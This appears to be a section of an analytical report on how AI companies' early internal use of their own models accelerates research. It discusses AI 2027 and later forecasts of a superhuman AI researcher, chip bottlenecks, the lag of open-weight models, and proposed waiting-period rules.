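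Faster progress also widens the gap between internal and public models, even if the company releases every model after two months. In the example, the internal model was ahead in May by 2.2 months of progress at the reference rate, which was how much the company achieved in two months. By November it was ahead by 3.2 months.

Extending this reasoning, Cotra thinks that if better models speed up researchers, who then improve the models sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But discoveries also get harder to make, which would slow progress.

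### AI 2027 and the forecasts of November 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, depicts this kind of feedback. A fictional leading company uses each new model to help build the next, and its research gets faster with every generation. Not everyone on the team considered this the most likely outcome. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Several team members expected the main events later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

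The group's forecasts then moved back and forth. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) forecast that full automation of coding would come three to five years later than the group's earlier model had predicted, partly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Their median dates for an AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

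One of their August methods was a simple extrapolation of how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making them twice as fast, so the uplift minus one was 1. An uplift of 20x was enough for full automation of coding, so this number had to reach 19. If it doubled every five months, that would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028.

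METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts in November. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

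They tried several methods, some of which leave out further feedback.

| Method | Feedback from further automation | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | No | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's reported labour uplift | No | Mid-2028 |
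| Full model, given an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 (median) |
| Full model, also given 1.2 in May 2026 | Yes | Later than the row above |

Feedback only partly explains why the full model gives such an early date. Simulations that reach 1.7 by November usually assume that AI already had good research judgement by September. Adding the May figure delays the result because it makes growth since May slower than in most of the simulations that reach 1.7.

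The forecasts may put too much confidence in one number. Lifland and colleagues call METR's heavily redacted assessment their biggest source of evidence. They also published quickly and could not determine why their model had been so wrong. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not measure the benefit of early access, because the 1.7 figure includes help that public models could have given.

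### Why chips can slow the feedback

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats coding and "research taste" separately because a company's chips limit how many ideas it can test. Research taste is the skill of choosing a direction, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI can write the code, further improvements in coding help less and less, because computing power limits progress. Better taste can still help, since it gets more out of each experiment. With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, going from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence takes months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

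A better method improves the staff's tools only after the company has trained a model with it, which also takes time. When Lifland and colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model in August, the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

*AI 2027* answers the objection about computing power. According to *ai 2027*, a web page that reproduces passages from Astral Codex Ten, about half of AI's growth since 2020 has come from using chips more efficiently. If that part went ten times as fast while the supply of computing power stayed fixed, overall progress would still be five times as fast. But this assumes that methods can improve ten times as fast, and finding better methods requires experiments. The scenario replies more modestly that scarce computing power would slow research, but that more intelligent researchers would still find small ways to save time.

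Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three steps. A better model provides more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces a better model. Davidson thinks METR's assessment is strong evidence for the first step, because Anthropic seems to have got a lot of extra labour from about two years' worth of model improvement.

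The assessment provides less evidence on the second step, where the shortage of chips matters most. Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps. But the same evidence is consistent with progress reaching a limit at several times today's speed. Some methods may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without larger training runs. Davidson concludes that the feedback could go either way and is less bullish than the AI Futures Project.

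Such a limit would also shrink the head start from early access. If s levelled off at 3, internal and public models would soon be about equally useful for research, so a company would gain almost nothing from having its models two months early, however fast it was progressing.

### Other leading companies

Two companies with equally good internal models have no head start over each other, however long they keep those models internal. Both have a head start over a company that waits for the models to be released.

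Whether Mythos Preview gave Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI depends on what OpenAI's staff were using in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had a working version of GPT-5.5 by 2 April and released it on 23 April. GPT-5.5 scores about 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Opus 4.6 about 155, though the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's staff probably had a better model than Opus 4.6 for at least a few weeks, which would have reduced Anthropic's advantage. Even so, Greenblatt thought in April that Anthropic was getting more help from AI than OpenAI was.

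The advantage can also pass from one company to another. If one company's internal model speeds up its progress by a factor of 1.5 and a rival's does so by 1.4, the first company gains 0.3 months of progress on the rival in three months. It loses that gain if the rival then has the better model by the same margin for three months. Sottiaux's remark about Astra suggests that OpenAI thought it had such an advantage by late summer.

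A company a generation behind is in a worse position. Suppose its newest internal model is as good as the leader's was six months ago. If it used only its own models, it would fall another 2.5 months behind the leader over the half-year in the example.

But the company could use the leader's public models instead. If the leader released everything after two months, the company would lose only one month. The leader's release gap therefore limits its head start over any rival that can buy its models and will accept its terms and trust it with code. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, this limit would disappear and rivals would have to rely on their own models.

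### Researchers without internal models

Researchers at universities, small companies and nonprofits can use the same public models as a large rival, but can rarely afford to use them as heavily. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the 31 million tokens used in a 36-hour research run inside a leading company with the roughly 3 million that a $200-a-month subscription would allow at most in the same time. At list prices, the company's tokens would be worth about $1,250 and the subscriber's about $125. A researcher could pay for one run of the larger size, but perhaps not for one every day.

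Researchers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Estimates of the lag depend on the test and the date.

| Source | Comparison with the best public closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
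| Mozilla | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and that lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. An average such as Epoch AI's therefore shows the usual lag better than a measurement on any single date. Epoch AI puts the average difference in ability at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

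In Mozilla's data, the length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up on this measure. But the trends might not continue, since it is easier to repeat another company's result than to achieve it first.

All four estimates start from public closed models, so they leave out companies' internal lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic's average internal lead of about 63 days is typical, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about five months behind the best internal models in early December, and Amazon Ergo about eight months.

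In the May to November example, a researcher whose model was always five months behind the leading company's would have made 2.2 months less progress than the company. With an eight-month lag, the gap would have been 2.7 months, the same as with no AI at all. These figures exaggerate the importance of early access for most such researchers, because the calculation assumes they have as many chips as the company. A university group with a few dozen chips would be far behind even if it received every model on the day it was finished.

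Open-weight models have some advantages that a lag in days doesn't capture. For example, researchers studying how models work may find an older open-weight model more useful than a newer closed one, because they can examine the open model's internal activity.

### What a waiting period would cost

The formula can also estimate the effect of rules that make companies wait. Three writers proposed such rules in late 2026, partly to slow the feedback between models and research:

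- Dario Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one.
- Brinton wants companies to use only publicly released models for their own research.
- Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a model help build its successor only after it had been public for at least 90 days.

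In the example, a company would have lost about 1.0 months of progress over the half-year under Amodei's rule with a 60-day wait, or 1.5 months with a 90-day wait. Under Brinton's rule, it would have lost 1.0 months if it took two months to release each model. Under Patel's rule, the same company would have had to wait five months in all and lost 2.2 months of progress.

Only Brinton's and Patel's rules would remove the head start over customers. Under Amodei's rule as Patel describes it, a company could use a model for research after 90 days even if it never released the model. Brinton's rule would give companies a reason to release models sooner, since each day of delay would also hold up their own research. A company that could safely do so might cut its release gap to a week and lose very little. Patel's rule would still require a 90-day wait, which Patel hopes would give developers time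 to learn from public use and improve alignment before the next model.

A rule that bound only one company would move the advantage to its rivals. If Anthropic had waited 90 days and OpenAI had not, OpenAI would have gained the 1.5 months, assuming their models were equally good. Patel therefore wants the rule to cover the entire industry. Brinton believes that an American rule of this kind would still leave the United States ahead of China. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one, which gives his view some support. But Chinese companies may also have better models that they haven't released.
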